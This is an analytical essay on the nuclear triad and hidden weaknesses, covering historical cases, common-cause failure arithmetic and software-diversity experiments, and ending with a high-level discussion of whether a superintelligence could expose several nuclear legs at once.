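A base near the Soviet Union shortened American bombers' flight to their targets, but also Soviet bombers' flight to the base. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) weighed both effects in comparing bases for the bombers of 1956 to 1961. They measured each base's distance from its targets, from good entry points into Soviet defences, from its supplies, and from the places where an attack on it might start. They then worked out how these distances together affected the cost of extending the bombers' range, the cost of supply, and the number of bombers lost in the air and on the ground.

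According to RAND, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked in 1952 for the first phase of the work to be sped up. The analysts finished it in 1953 and briefed it widely to the Air Staff and the commands. They concentrated on the overseas bases because these were then "the most critical soft spot."

Both sides knew roughly where the bases were and how far bombers could fly, so the Air Force missed this weakness more for lack of analysis than for lack of information. Soviet planners could have done the same analysis, but nothing in the public record shows whether they did.

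Force diversity gave little protection at the time, because the United States had no long-range missiles. Its heavy B-36 bombers could reach the Soviet Union from North America, but much of the rest of the force needed bases or refuelling abroad. Soviet weakness was probably the best protection. The United States was lucky to discover the problem while the Soviet Union, which had tested its first nuclear weapon only in 1949, still had few bombs to use against the bases.

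The Air Force moved many of the bombers home, and later kept some of those it sent abroad on alert, ready to take off quickly. But in February 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) had already warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against ICBMs. They called their findings tentative and their first look at the subject somewhat primitive. Still, they gave the warning more than three years before the Soviet Union first tested an ICBM successfully. They could do so because engineers could already imagine this kind of weapon.

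### The W47 warhead

The W47 was the warhead on the first two versions of the Polaris missile, which entered service in 1960. It had a mechanical safety device to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, which had to move out of the way before the warhead could work. In the mid-1960s, checks on warheads in service showed that the device deteriorated with age and could jam. By the most widely repeated estimate, as many as three quarters of the warheads might have failed. The United States repaired or replaced them over the next few years.

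A successful test had not revealed the fault. In May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris with a live W47 about 1,100 miles across the Pacific, and the warhead exploded with a yield of 600 kilotons. Warrior Maven's *America Had a Problem With Its Nuclear Warheads Freezing* describes this as the only complete American test of a strategic missile with its nuclear warhead. The test gave strong evidence that the design could work, but little indication of how other W47s would perform after several years on a submarine.

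Unlike a detection breakthrough, the fault left the submarines hidden and able to launch their missiles, but many of the warheads might not have exploded. Bombers and ICBMs carried other warheads, so both legs offered protection against the fault. The newer Polaris A-3 entered service in 1964 with a different warhead, so from then on part of the submarine force could have retaliated even if every W47 had failed.

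There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union knew about the fault, so it probably did little harm to deterrence.

Serious warhead problems were fairly common. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) reported in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that a third of the warhead designs put into the American stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three quarters of those cases, nuclear testing had also revealed the problem. Designers had considered each warhead reliable and adequately tested when it entered service. Some problems came from ageing or the conditions in which crews kept the weapons, and others from gaps in the designers' understanding of how they worked.

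The W68 warhead on the Poseidon submarine missile and the W84 on a ground-launched cruise missile both produced smaller explosions in tests than experienced designers had predicted, and the shortfalls were still unexplained in 1987. A smaller explosion is much less serious than a failure, but it shows that an owner can be wrong about even a fairly new weapon.

Miller and colleagues worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and were arguing against tighter limits on nuclear tests. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, drew a different conclusion in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, also from 1987. He reviewed 14 designs with problems that supporters of testing often cited, and judged that they had little if any relevance to the stockpile at the time, which he considered very reliable.

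They disagreed mostly about the future. If the 14 designs are the third that the Livermore report counted, the United States had deployed about 42 designs since 1958 and later found a significant problem in 14 of them. This is the closest figure to a failure rate in the public record, because it includes the designs that had no such problem. But it covers only warheads, which their owner can take apart and inspect. The owner would find it much harder to check for a new sensor in an opponent's laboratory.

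### Soviet submarines that were not hidden

The Soviet submarine force came closest to having the most dangerous kind of weakness, one that only the opponent knows about. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began sending Yankee-class missile submarines on patrol within range of the American coast. The submarines were noisy, and the fairly short range of their missiles forced them to cross oceans where the United States had placed microphones on the seabed. Quieter American submarines could then follow some of them, sometimes for weeks.

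Owen Cote's history *The Third Battle* (2003) describes how the American navy used its lead in underwater listening. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that American intelligence against Soviet submarines and mobile missiles was much better than most accounts of the nuclear balance assume. Much of the evidence is still classified, so outsiders cannot say what share of Soviet submarines the United States could have found on a given day.

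John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He recruited others, and the ring operated until 1985. The codes it supplied let Soviet intelligence read American naval messages, which helped reveal how well the Americans could follow Soviet submarines. A government relying on its own estimates of how quiet its submarines were might have taken much longer to find out.

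The Soviet navy later sent missile submarines with longer-range missiles to patrol near home, where its other forces could protect them, and it built quieter boats. Soviet engineers had begun work on the longer-range missile before Walker started spying, so his spying is a more plausible cause of the quieter boats. Those took many years to arrive, and the older, noisier ones had to stay in service until then.

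ICBMs were the main hedge. They carried most of the Soviet Union's long-range warheads, so losing every submarine at sea would not have removed its ability to retaliate. Following one submarine in peacetime is also much easier than sinking all of them at the start of a war, before any can fire.

However, besides its work on submarines, the United States was making its missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, and Long and Green describe efforts to track mobile missiles. The Soviet Union therefore faced growing threats to several parts of its force over the same years, although there is no good evidence that the United States could ever have destroyed all of them at once.

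The United States kept an important part of this advantage secret for years and did not attack. Soviet ICBMs may have deterred an attack, or American leaders may never have wanted one. The case fits the argument for force diversity, but it cannot show that diversity prevented an attack.

### How the GAO checked the feared weaknesses

In April 1990 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked the GAO to assess the nuclear modernisation programmes of the Carter, Reagan and Bush administrations. The auditors compared bombers, ICBMs and submarines on 30 years of costs and seven measures, including survival, accuracy, reliability and communications. They considered attacks ranging from complete surprise to ample warning. Chelimsky (1992), in *Unclassified Summary Statement on the GAO Triad Project*, called it the first such comparison of test and performance data in at least three decades.

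According to the record of the 1993 hearing, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994), the auditors used about 250 major technical reports, including 33 on the sea leg and 43 on the Soviet threat, and held more than 200 interviews. As well as cost, they considered whether one leg could hedge against a breakthrough that affected another.

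The reports' weakest point was that most of their data came from the Pentagon. The Pentagon refused to release reliability data for the warhead on the MX, later named the Peacekeeper. It also gave the auditors a false figure for how visible the B-1B bomber was to radar, which they discovered only because somebody sent them an internal memo by mistake. Chelimsky said the auditors had no such problems with submarine detection, where they saw all the data they needed, including intelligence too secret to describe in their reports.

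### Breakthroughs that never came

The GAO rejected the claims of coming Soviet breakthroughs and judged that no foreseeable technology could reliably locate even one American missile submarine on patrol, "much less the entire fleet." Chelimsky added that the fleet would survive even if such a technology did exist.

Some of the fears were that radar satellites might detect the slight disturbance a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Experts doubted this, as *Reflections on the GAO Report on the Nuclear Triad* (Hafemeister, 1997) explained, because the signals are very faint and a submarine can weaken them by going a little deeper. An opponent would also need a very large number of satellites and enough computing power to use their data almost immediately. Satellites and computers have become much cheaper since 1997, which makes this last requirement easier to meet but does not make the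 signals stronger.

The GAO's long-term forecast deserves more caution than its account of the tests. Auditors with full access can check the detection methods that scientists have proposed, but not one that nobody has thought of or that an opponent has kept secret. No government has publicly shown since 1993 that it can find American missile submarines on patrol, so the forecast has held up well so far.

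The other famous fear was the "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles would supposedly be able to destroy almost all American ICBMs in their silos. Chelimsky gave three reasons for thinking that officials had overstated it:

- They had assumed the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, explosive power and reliability all at once, although only a nuclear war could have settled some of the uncertainties.
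- They had ignored the submarines and alert bombers, whose thousands of warheads would probably have made Soviet leaders hesitate.
- They had ignored the American warning system, which would have given leaders time to respond.

Only the point about Soviet missiles concerns whether the silos would have survived. Warning and the other legs would have let the United States retaliate even if the silos were vulnerable, which is how the hedge was meant to work. The GAO therefore showed that the country was much safer than the phrase "window of vulnerability" suggested, but not that the silos were safe on their own.

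### Did the Pentagon accept the findings?

William Perry, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the study was excellent and he agreed with most of its conclusions. He objected most strongly to using the cost of each warhead that would reach its target as the deciding test. He argued that nuclear weapons exist to deter, and that such a calculation cannot measure how credible they look to an opponent.

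Perry described how the United States expected a treaty to limit it to 1,750 warheads at sea. The cheapest way to deploy them was to stop building submarines and missiles and use about nine boats, which might have left only two submarines on patrol in each ocean. The cost per warhead would have been low, but an opponent would have had far fewer submarines to find. Perry also wrote that the triad hedges against the "unforeseen catastrophic failure of a single leg."

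This doesn't really contradict the GAO, because a country can insure against a breakthrough without claiming that one is coming.

The Pentagon also defended its forecasts of Soviet air defences, pointing out that intelligence projections are always wrong to some extent. Chelimsky replied that honest errors should go in both directions. The auditors had found that the Pentagon rarely if ever understated a threat and usually overstated it greatly. The argument is strong because random errors would not consistently favour larger budgets.

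Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the hearing for the committee, concluded that exaggerated threats were the main reason for the large modernisation programme. One of his examples was a 1976 report by Team B, a group of outside experts whom the CIA had asked to challenge its estimates, which said that Soviet air defences might already be able to stop most, if not all, American bombers entering Soviet airspace. Such defences never appeared. His article supports the GAO but relies heavily on the same study, so it is not an independent check.

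He also quoted Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, who openly defended worst-case planning by saying, "You can't afford to be wrong." Weinberger had a point, since the failure of a nuclear force could kill millions of people. But Hafemeister replied that if officials always present the worst case, Congress can't tell which dangers are serious. It may then pay for protection against a well-known threat while neglecting a more mundane problem, such as a warhead part that wears out.

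The same study found signs that some American weapons were weaker than officials claimed. The Pentagon had published the B-1B's radar visibility only from the front, although the aircraft was much easier to detect from the side and rear. Estimates of the Peacekeeper's accuracy rested on fewer than 25 launches, and the Air Force had cut the missile's tests from eight a year to three. Somebody in the Air Force clearly knew about the B-1B's problems, even if Congress did not. A government can be wrong about its forces because the people who know about a weakness have reasons not to report it.

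### What the pattern can and cannot show

Each of the three real weaknesses affected at most one leg, and the owner had years to respond. Owners could repair warheads or move bombers before anyone attacked, and even the Soviet navy had time to design new submarines. This is what one would expect if force diversity were a good hedge, since another leg was usually available while the owner fixed the problem.

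But the three cases are not a fair sample. Two are American, partly because American records are more open. A country that discovers a weakness in an opponent's forces may also keep it secret for decades. If the United States can follow Russian or Chinese submarines today, or if Russia or China has found a weakness in American forces, the evidence is unlikely to be in any published history.

The way people look for weaknesses also affects what they find. RAND was studying bases and the weapons laboratories were studying warheads, so each found problems in one kind of force. Neither was likely to uncover a fault that affected bombers, ICBMs and submarines together. Modern states run programmes to find weaknesses in their own forces, but these too may miss a problem that falls between the remits of two programmes.

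The long response times may be the least reliable part of the pattern, because the known cases include no attacks. No nuclear-armed country has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear forces in a war. If an attacker had secretly discovered a weakness and used it at once, the owner would have had no time to repair it. Owners in the known cases often had time for repairs, but they had much of that time because their opponents were cautious.

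## How much does diversity help when failures are linked?

In October 1963 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, tried to estimate how unlucky the United States would have to be to need all the missiles the Pentagon wanted. McNamara's staff had asked for 1,200 Minuteman missiles, partly in case several things went wrong together. Kaysen sent his comments to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, in a note that the State Department has published and lists under 25 October in its document list *October 1963*.

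Kaysen counted six unfavourable assumptions: Soviet defences would be strong, the Soviet missile force would be as large as analysts thought possible, its missiles would be unusually reliable and accurate, and American weapons would work less well and survive less often than expected. He gave each an even chance of being true, which he thought was generous, and put the chance of all six at 1 in 64. He asked, "How much insurance against this unlikely contingency should we buy?" A force of 950 missiles would have saved about a billion dollars over five years.

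Multiplying one half by itself six times gives the right answer, 1 in 64, only if the six assumptions are independent, meaning that learning that one is true does not change the probability of the others. Kaysen did not say that they were independent, and some of them probably weren't. A Soviet government determined to threaten American missiles would probably build more missiles and improve them at the same time.

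Suppose there was an even chance of such an effort, and each of the four assumptions about the Soviet Union was 80 per cent likely if it happened and 20 per cent likely if it did not. Each assumption still has a 50 per cent chance by itself, but the chance that all six hold rises from 1.6 per cent to about 5 per cent. Multiplying the chances as if they were independent therefore made the combination look less likely than it was. Kaysen may still have been right about the missiles, since an even chance was probably too high for most of the assumptions.

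### Three legs, three ways to fail

The same problem affects the argument for a triad. Suppose each leg has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden weakness that would let an opponent disable it. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

If each leg has a 10 per cent chance of having a weakness, and the weaknesses are independent, the chance that all three legs have one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Each extra leg makes a total failure ten times less likely.

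When one shared cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear power industry with leading the study of such failures and date its first guideline on modelling them to 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of each component's risk that comes from the shared cause. The model assumes that every component fails if that cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*.

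If beta is one tenth, each leg's 10 per cent risk consists of a 1 per cent risk from the shared cause and a 9 per cent risk of its own. All three legs fail if the shared cause occurs, or if it doesn't and each leg happens to have its own weakness:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

The chance that all the legs fail is about 1.1 per cent, roughly 11 times what it would be if they failed independently, even though nine tenths of each leg's risk is still independent of the others.

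Legs can also be linked because the same opponent is looking for all their weaknesses. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a powerful discoverer exists, and that it would find a usable weakness in any given leg with a probability of 60 per cent. If there is no such discoverer, the probability is about 4.4 per cent, which keeps each leg's overall risk at 10 per cent. The chance of losing all three is then:

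0.1 × 0.6³ + 0.9 × 0.044³ ≈ 0.022

The breakthrough could come from a very good research programme or from a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

| Number of legs | Chance all fail if independent | Chance all fail with a shared cause | Chance all fail with a shared discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
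| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

With a shared cause, the overall risk stays at 1 per cent or more however many legs the state adds. If the state instead halved the shared risk to 0.5 per cent, the overall risk with three legs would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Fixing the shared cause is much more useful to the state than building a fourth leg, if it knows what the cause is.

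A fourth leg helps more against a shared discoverer, because the discoverer might not find that leg's weakness. This benefit shrinks as the discoverer gets better. If it had a 90 per cent chance of finding each weakness, and each leg's overall risk stayed at 10 per cent, the chance of losing all three legs would be about 7.3 per cent. With a fourth leg, the chance of losing every leg would fall only to 6.6 per cent.

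If the legs are linked, a government that learns of successful attacks on the secrecy of two should also be very worried about the third. The chance that the third is compromised too is 10 per cent if the legs are independent, but rises to nearly 60 per cent with a shared cause or a shared discoverer.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault disables every leg, when it could disable two and leave the third working. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk studies of commercial reactors mostly use more detailed models. Those models need data on past failures, which reactor operators have but nuclear force planners mostly lack.

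### Why the weaknesses need not be similar

The mathematics of the shared discoverer resembles a result from software engineering. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes how Eckhardt and Lee started by observing that some tasks are harder than others. Two programmers working separately are both more likely to fail on a hard task than on an easy one, so their programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

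For two programs with the same average failure rate, the chance that both fail on the same task is the square of that average plus the variance of the failure rate across tasks. In the nuclear example, a powerful discoverer corresponds to a hard task. The average risk is 10 per cent, which squared is 1 per cent, and the variance adds about 2.8 percentage points, giving the 3.8 per cent in the table for two legs.

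The legs of a nuclear force can be linked even if their weaknesses have nothing technical in common. An opponent good enough to find a flaw in how submarines hide is also more likely to find an unrelated flaw in how bombers take off. The link is stronger when the owner is less certain about the opponent's ability.

### The programmers who failed together

Computer scientists have directly tested the assumption that failures are independent. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed making software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking a majority vote. This would work extremely well if the versions failed independently.

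Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program for a simple missile defence system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

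Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases in which two or more failed.

Programs from both universities shared these failures, so copying probably doesn't explain them. The students often found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the limited precision of a computer.

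Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process too casual. In their own experiment, which used six programming languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

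Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same case. The UCLA researchers had not reported how often theirs did. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs and also rejected the idea that programs fail independently. This strongly supports the original result, because the NASA programmers had used methods much closer to those the critics recommended.

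In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed less than a tenth as often as single programs, and the researchers did not conclude that diversity was useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found a similar pattern in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected, but voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131.

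### How far does the comparison go?

Nuclear legs should be less closely linked than these programs, because the students were all solving one problem, whereas a silo and a submarine survive for different physical reasons. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses the term "functional diversity" for systems that do the same job on different principles, such as aircraft instruments that measure speed in different ways. A nuclear state also needs only one working leg, not a majority.

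Knight and Leveson chose their test cases at random, but an opponent would look for conditions in which several legs are weak and could attack then, which makes the comparison less comforting. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that the legs would fail independently, but it doesn't measure how closely their failures are linked.

Testing can't settle that either. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. No nuclear force has faced even one full attack, so a government that puts its force's chance of total failure at 0.1 per cent rather than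 2 per cent is relying mostly on judgement.

### What do the legs share?

An analyst can at least look for shared causes by listing what the legs have in common. The American legs share several things:

| Shared system | Legs that depend on it | What a failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and the command network | All three | Leave surviving weapons without an order |
| Warning satellites and radars | ICBMs and bombers | Leave too little time to launch or take off |
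| Communications satellites | All three, with other links as backup | Delay or block orders |
| Warhead laboratories and suppliers | All three | Put the same fault into several weapons |

Command and control is the most serious of these, since all three legs need an order before they can retaliate. The United States has several ways to send that order, but some of them serve more than one leg. For example, a fault that grounded the E-6B relay aircraft would weaken the backup for both submarines and ICBMs.

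Someone who found a way to blind or deceive the warning system could threaten ICBMs and bombers together without learning anything new about either. Submarines depend less on warning because those at sea can survive without it, which is a good reason to keep them alongside ICBMs and bombers.

Shared suppliers are easy to overlook. In 2019 American officials found that a cheap commercial capacitor might not last long enough in either the B61-12 bomb or an updated version of the W88 submarine warhead. They found the problem before production and it disabled no deployed weapons, but it delayed both programmes by more than a year and shows how one ordinary part can affect two legs. Britain's submarines carry Trident missiles from a pool shared with the United States, so a serious fault in Trident could weaken both allies at once.

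### The 2010 missile outage

On 23 October 2010, F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with 50 Minuteman missiles. The Independent reported that this was a third of the missiles at the base and one ninth of all American ICBMs.

Five underground control centres watched over the 50 missiles and could take over from one another, but all five used the same communications system and had to take turns sending messages. In Cronk (2010), *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, an Air Force spokesman said one centre appeared not to have waited for its turn. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem.

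Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. Pessin (2010) reports in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s.

Officials and outsiders disagreed about how serious the outage was. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) relayed an account in which crews in the bunkers could no longer communicate with the missiles. Both accounts could be true if the airborne backup still worked.

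The outage did not affect submarines, bombers or the other 400 ICBMs, so force diversity would have protected the United States if an attack had come that morning. The outage is better evidence of how backups within a leg can fail together. A single control centre could disrupt the other four through the system they shared, so the five centres were not independent layers of protection.

### Can extra protection add danger?

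An extra leg might make a nuclear force less safe, as well as waste money. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection can make a system less safe. He was writing about proposals to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001, and he gave three reasons.

Sagan warned that adding guards can make a site less secure in three ways. The first is common-mode error. Each new guard might help a thief, and one insider may be able to defeat all the other guards. If one guard in 1,000 would do this, a site with 10 guards has about a 1 per cent chance of employing such a person, and a site with 100 has a chance of nearly 10 per cent. The second is "social shirking", when people take less care because they expect others to catch a problem. The third is overcompensation, when managers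 who feel safer take more risks.

All three can apply to nuclear forces. A new leg adds weapons, bases and crews, which creates more chances for an accident, a theft or an unauthorised launch. Officials may neglect a fault in one leg because they trust the others, or take a harder line in a crisis because they believe their forces are safe.

A backup can create a new danger. The United States kept an armed B-52 flying near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications failed, the crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, the United States could have lost the radar and its backup together, and might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

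Arms Control Wonk (2009), an arms control blog, applied Sagan's argument to Pakistan. It doubted a press report about Pakistan's plans for securing its weapons, but warned that keeping a second arsenal outside the normal depots could create new risks. Such dispersal would help protect a second strike by making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy, but it can also make them easier to steal.

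Other researchers have broadly supported Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the effect is possible, but not how large it is at a real base. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) supports all three of Sagan's reasons and adds a fourth.

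In the example with 10 per cent risks, a fourth leg lowers the chance of total failure by about 0.07 percentage points when the legs have a shared cause of failure. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an opponent would attack after such a failure, the leg prevents an attack in about one case in 15,000. With a shared discoverer, it prevents an attack in about one case in 1,150. To decide whether the leg is worthwhile, a state would have to compare these figures with the chance that the leg itself causes a disaster over the same period. Most accidents would do far less harm than a nuclear attack, so the leg could be worth having even if an accident were more likely. But an unauthorised launch or a false alarm could start the war that the leg was meant to prevent.

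## Could a superintelligence find weaknesses in several forces at once?

A superintelligence would be an extreme case of the shared discoverer in the last section, a single research effort able to find unrelated weaknesses in several legs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI could locate missile submarines, pinpoint mobile launchers, and enable a missile defence that stops any retaliation. If one state gained all of these capabilities within a few years, its opponent could no longer count on one leg to make up for the failure of another.

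The word "superintelligence" has recently become confusing in the United States. The Navy now uses "Super Intelligence" in official documents to mean ordinary AI, following an order from Donald Trump in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy seeks 'Super Intelligence' concepts for SSN(X) layout* (2026). When the Navy asks companies to use "Super Intelligence" to help design its next attack submarine, it means the AI tools that companies have today, not a machine that outperforms the best human researchers.

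### What *Superintelligence Strategy* argues and what it asserts

The paper mainly proposes that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any of them from seeking dominance through AI. Its claims about nuclear forces help explain why a state might feel threatened enough to do that.

Hendrycks and colleagues give arguments for two of their points. The first is that a superintelligence would matter much more than any single new weapon because it would speed up all military innovation. This follows fairly directly from the definition, if the machine can do research and its owner can build what it designs. The second is that fear of a rival's breakthrough can tempt a government to act first. They cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States, which considered crippling China's nuclear programme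 in the early 1960s. These examples show that the fear is realistic, but not that the feared weapons are possible.

The claims about particular weapons are mostly assertions. The passage on "superweapons" gives about a sentence each to the transparent ocean, the tracking of mobile launchers and the perfect missile defence, and doesn't explain how any would work. It adds "unknown unknowns", which nobody can check. The value of force diversity depends mainly on whether one state would get several of these weapons at about the same time, but the passage treats them as separate possibilities and doesn't address that question.

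There are three ways in which one advance in AI could reach several legs.

| Route | What the AI would do | Forces it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared observation | Combine existing data to expose routines | Mobile ICBMs, dispersed bombers, and submarines near port |
| Shared support systems | Find flaws in software or codes | All three legs, through their orders and warning |
| Faster research | Make unrelated discoveries in the same few years | Potentially all three legs, and missiles in flight |

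### Shared observation

In any nuclear force, crews routinely change over, supplies arrive, and submarines return to port for maintenance. A system that compares millions of these events could notice patterns that no person would, even if an analyst may learn very little from any one of them.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues took this danger seriously in *AI and International Security* (2026), which they wrote for OpenAI, partly from interviews with senior security officials. Anne Neuberger, a former White House adviser on cyber security, told them that enemies might find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations." The paper separates technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world, from social secrets, which are facts about what people do and decide, such as a patrol schedule. A state protects social secrets by keeping documents safe, but also by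 relying on human behaviour being hard to predict. AI could weaken the second protection by making behaviour easier to predict, even if the documents stay safe.

Many weak clues can together locate a submarine. Suppose a navy divides part of the ocean into 10,000 squares and knows only that a submarine is in one of them. Suppose also that a clue pointing to a square is twice as likely to appear if the submarine is there as if it is elsewhere. One clue raises the chance that the submarine is in that square from 0.01 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Ten independent clues pointing to the same square raise it to about 9 per cent, and twenty raise it to about 99 per cent.

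The example also shows the method's limits. A clue adds nothing if it is equally likely wherever the submarine is, and combining many such clues doesn't help. Clues also add much less if they share a source of error, such as a decoy that fools several sensors. Old clues lose their value as the submarine moves.

Mobile launchers are the force most exposed to this kind of analysis. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the United States probably already collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can digest. Governments also display their launchers at parades, which gives anyone pictures for training image-recognition software. Winter-Levy thought AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker had to search. That seems plausible, because AI already recognises objects well in large sets of images.

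Submarines on patrol are much harder to detect, as Winter-Levy explained. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to hear that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite radar, but there is very little data for most of the ocean. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that AI may greatly improve sensors, but that physics limits how much usable information gets through churning water.

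Better analysis of existing data could therefore expose mobile launchers, bombers at temporary airfields and submarines near their bases without exposing the submarines that matter most for retaliation. It would be almost no help against silos.

The danger varies by country. By the estimates given earlier, submarines and mobile launchers together carry roughly 70 per cent of Russia's deployed long-range warheads and just over half of those assigned to China's long-range forces. The United States has no mobile ICBMs, so this route mainly threatens its submarines, and only if they produce a usable signal.

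Shared observation is also the easiest route to keep secret, and weaknesses known only to the attacker are the most dangerous. Winter-Levy noted that rivals would notice an ocean full of new sensors or a huge missile defence, but might not notice that an intelligence agency had become much better at analysing data it already had.

### Shared support systems

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could interfere with the command, warning and communications systems that the legs share.

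According to Lawfare, American nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so an attacker can't hack them directly, but it might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Winter-Levy considered such an attack the most uncertain part of the subject and the most plausible way for AI to weaken command and control. He thought it would be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it.

Codes are another shared weakness. Pruet and colleagues list breakthroughs in code-breaking among the advances that could disturb deterrence, because an opponent might read messages or send false ones. They also describe "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a state records encrypted messages it can't yet read and waits for a better method. Governments are replacing older codes with new ones designed to resist quantum computers, but Pruet and colleagues worry that AI could find mathematical weaknesses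 in those too.

A mathematical breakthrough could let an opponent read encrypted messages, as John Walker's stolen codes let the Soviet Union do, but on many networks at once and without a spy who might get caught. Old messages could reveal routines, equipment faults and war plans for every leg of the nuclear force, which would make shared observation more effective, though they would rarely give a weapon's current position.

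However, some codes don't depend on mathematical problems that a cleverer machine might solve. A one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Calculation can't break it if people use it correctly. The difficulty is delivering the keys and keeping them secret.

The size of the command system also gives some protection. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, counted more than 150 separate systems in the American network. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, puts the figure at more than 250, probably because it defines a system differently. The systems use different radio frequencies and software, and some are barely digital. A flaw in one program would probably not disable all of them, though the 2010 outage at F.E. Warren showed how one fault can spread through equipment that only looks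 independent.

An attacker would also struggle to know whether its method worked. Winter-Levy explained that it couldn't test the attack on the real network, since the owner might think a nuclear war was beginning. It would instead have to model a highly secret system from whatever it knew. A superintelligence could build a better model than human engineers, but it would still have to guess at anything nobody had observed.

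The defender, by contrast, can examine its own software in full. If both sides have AI of similar quality, the defender should have an advantage in finding flaws, provided that it looks for them and can repair them quickly. The United States is now replacing much of this network. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues that the work needs attention to governance and resilience as well as better equipment. New software could remove old weaknesses, but it could also create a shared one if several legs use it.

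### Faster research

AI could also speed up science so much that several unrelated breakthroughs arrive close together. Pruet and colleagues suppose, for example, that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 navies would have sensors that would otherwise have taken a century to develop. The last of the 12 planned US Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed, but sensing would already be 50 years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired.

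The arithmetic is easy to check for other speeds.

| Speed of research from 2030 | Years of normal progress by 2040 | Year in which sensors would normally reach that level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2040 |
| Twice as fast | 20 | 2050 |
| Five times as fast | 50 | 2080 |
| Ten times as fast | 100 | 2130 |

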